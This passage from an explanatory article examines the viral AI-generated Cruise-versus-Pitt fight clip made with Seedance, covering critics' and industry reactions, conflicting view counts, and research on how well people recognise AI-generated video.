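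### Viewers who were not impressed

Some people who knew the clip was AI thought the fight looked bad. The A.V. Club's *Deadpool & Wolverine writer thinks Hollywood's "over"* called it "another crappy AI video" and compared the excitement to the fuss over Sora, OpenAI's video generator. It said people had spent a week on videos of a pregnant Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then got bored and went back to "actual entertainment".

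No Film School criticized the clip's punches, cutting and choreography, but plenty of filmed fights have the same faults. A viewer who noticed them without knowing about Seedance might have concluded that Cruise and Pitt had made a mediocre film. The only complaint that points clearly to AI is that the faces or bodies sometimes look slightly wrong.

Aron Peterson and the journalists who followed him suspected that the clip used hidden stuntmen. This made some of its harshest critics the most inclined to think that part of it was real footage, but none of them believed that Cruise and Pitt had fought.

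### The industry's objections

In a statement that Deseret News printed, Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association, accused ByteDance's service of using American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale" and called on the company to stop. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, objected to the unauthorised use of its members' voices and likenesses, which it said undercut their ability to earn a living.

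These objections don't depend on anyone being deceived. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told The New York Times that even videos that "are not malicious in intent" could violate a person's right to control his or her image and voice. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, likewise files the case under complaints about intellectual property and likeness. The New York Times wrote that the video was "so convincing that it drew near immediate condemnation", but this described how good the video looked to organisations that knew it was AI-generated.

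### How often people saw the two videos

Reporters gave very different view counts, partly because they were counting different videos. TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood's Latest AI Boogeyman*, written the week after Robinson's posts, has a lower figure than some earlier articles.

| When | Views | Which video | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 48 hours of posting | 1.3 million | Apparently the First clip | IBTimes UK |
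| Evening of February 13 | More than 1.4 million | First clip | Stenzel |
| Evening of February 13 | More than 3 million | Dialogue clip | Stenzel |
| The following week | 1.7 million | Not stated | TheWrap |
| February 16 | More than 5 million | Not stated | Inside Edition |

TheWrap's figure of 1.7 million views probably refers to the First clip, because the Dialogue clip had already passed 3 million. The figure fits a video that got most of its views in the first two days and then grew slowly.

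Inside Edition's figure of 5 million views is harder to match to a video. The Dialogue clip could have gained another 2 million views over the weekend, or the programme may have added the two videos together, since they had about 4.4 million views between them on Friday evening. The figure is very unlikely to be for the First clip alone, whose views would have had to more than triple in three days if TheWrap's count is right.

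These numbers count views of posts on X, not people. Someone who returns to a post can add more than one view, and someone who scrolls past may add one without watching the fight. The numbers also leave out other users' uploads and files that people sent privately. They show that the videos reached a large audience, but not what that audience believed.

### How well people recognise AI video

Researchers have tested whether people can tell AI video from filmed video, though not with Robinson's clips. For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues recruited 973 American adults in November 2025. Each participant watched 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them filmed and half made with Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or the generator Midjourney. The researchers matched the filmed and AI videos by topic and never showed anyone both versions. After each video, participants said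 whether it was AI-generated or human-made.

Participants were right 62.5% of the time, or on about 11 of the 18 videos, while guessing would average nine. Individual scores ranged from 22% to 100%. As a group, participants didn't lean noticeably towards either answer.

Participants did overrate themselves against other people, by almost 13 percentile points on average. Those who were too sure of their individual judgments were more likely to call a video human-made and more willing to share it with family or friends. The study doesn't show that overconfidence made people more willing to share, but it suggests that those who pass a video on may not be the best judges of it.

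*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) used material closer to the First clip. In the study, 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production watched 36 silent clips of 8 to 12 seconds, half real and half AI-generated, and could replay each one as often as they liked. They were right 60% of the time overall but only 43% of the time on clips generated from text alone, which means they took most of those for real.

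Accuracy rose to 55% for text-to-video clips that imitated films. These clips are the closest match to Robinson's rooftop fight, which he made from two lines of text, but there were only two of them, and a different pair could easily have given a different figure.

Accuracy was much higher, at 79%, for clips that started from a still picture. Those clips were made with LTX Video and the text-only ones with Veo 3, so the gap may be due to the model rather than the starting picture. The researchers also report that participants tended to assume videos were AI, but on average people answered "AI" a little less than half the time.

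Neither study included Seedance, but Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested version 2.0 in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* They gave Seedance and eight other generators a text prompt and the first frame of real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies, and had each model generate what came next. Twenty university students then judged the results, mixed with the real videos, as "real", "generated" or "uncertain".

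| Video | Judged real | Uncertain | Judged generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage | 71.9% | 5.3% | 22.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 51.9% | 7.4% | 40.7% |

Seedance 2.0 was the hardest of the nine generators to recognise. The students judged its videos real more often than generated, and they were also wrong in more than a fifth of their judgments on real footage. With equal numbers of real and Seedance videos, about 58% of the videos they called real would have been real (71.9 ÷ (71.9 + 51.9)), only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

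Three students judged each of the 1,522 Seedance videos, and all three said 249 of them, about one in six, were real. Two more reviewers then looked at those 249 and agreed on 159, about a tenth of the original number. Someone who generates 20 videos and posts the most convincing one is choosing from the more realistic end of the range. But these videos started from a frame of real footage, which gave the model a real place, real light and often real people. Videos the same model generates from text alone may be easier to identify as fake.

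#### A short clip on a phone

People scrolling on a phone have a harder task in several ways than the participants in these studies. Nobody has told them that some of the videos are fake. The picture is small, and they may watch a video only once while doing something else. The students in Liang and colleagues' study could replay a video and look at 16 of its frames side by side.

Copying also removes detail. To imitate what happens as a video spreads, Liang and colleagues shrank videos, lowered their frame rate, compressed them again and added a news badge. Five set-ups of detection software caught an average of 46.0% of the generated videos before this treatment and 1.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't repeat the test with people. People may cope better, but a blurred copy hides some of the same flaws from them.

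Audiences are also used to dramatic lighting, computer-generated ruins and slightly unnatural stunts in action scenes, so a little artificiality in a film fight suggests AI less strongly than it would in a video of somebody cooking.

Other differences made Robinson's clips easier to identify as AI-generated. Most people know Cruise's and Pitt's faces far better than the faces of strangers in a test video, so they might notice a small error. The studies by Xue and colleagues and by Sarfraz and colleagues used silent videos, while the Dialogue clip has two familiar voices that could sound wrong, although Stenzel thought they sounded right. Above all, most of the documented copies came with some indication of where the fight came from.

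The studies make it quite believable that many people would have failed to identify the First clip as AI-generated from the picture alone. They don't measure how many did, because viewers on X also had Robinson's caption, the replies and, before long, the news coverage. Someone who received the saved file from a friend without a message would have been in much the same position as the students, except that the picture would have been smaller and the two very famous faces would have offered a clue.
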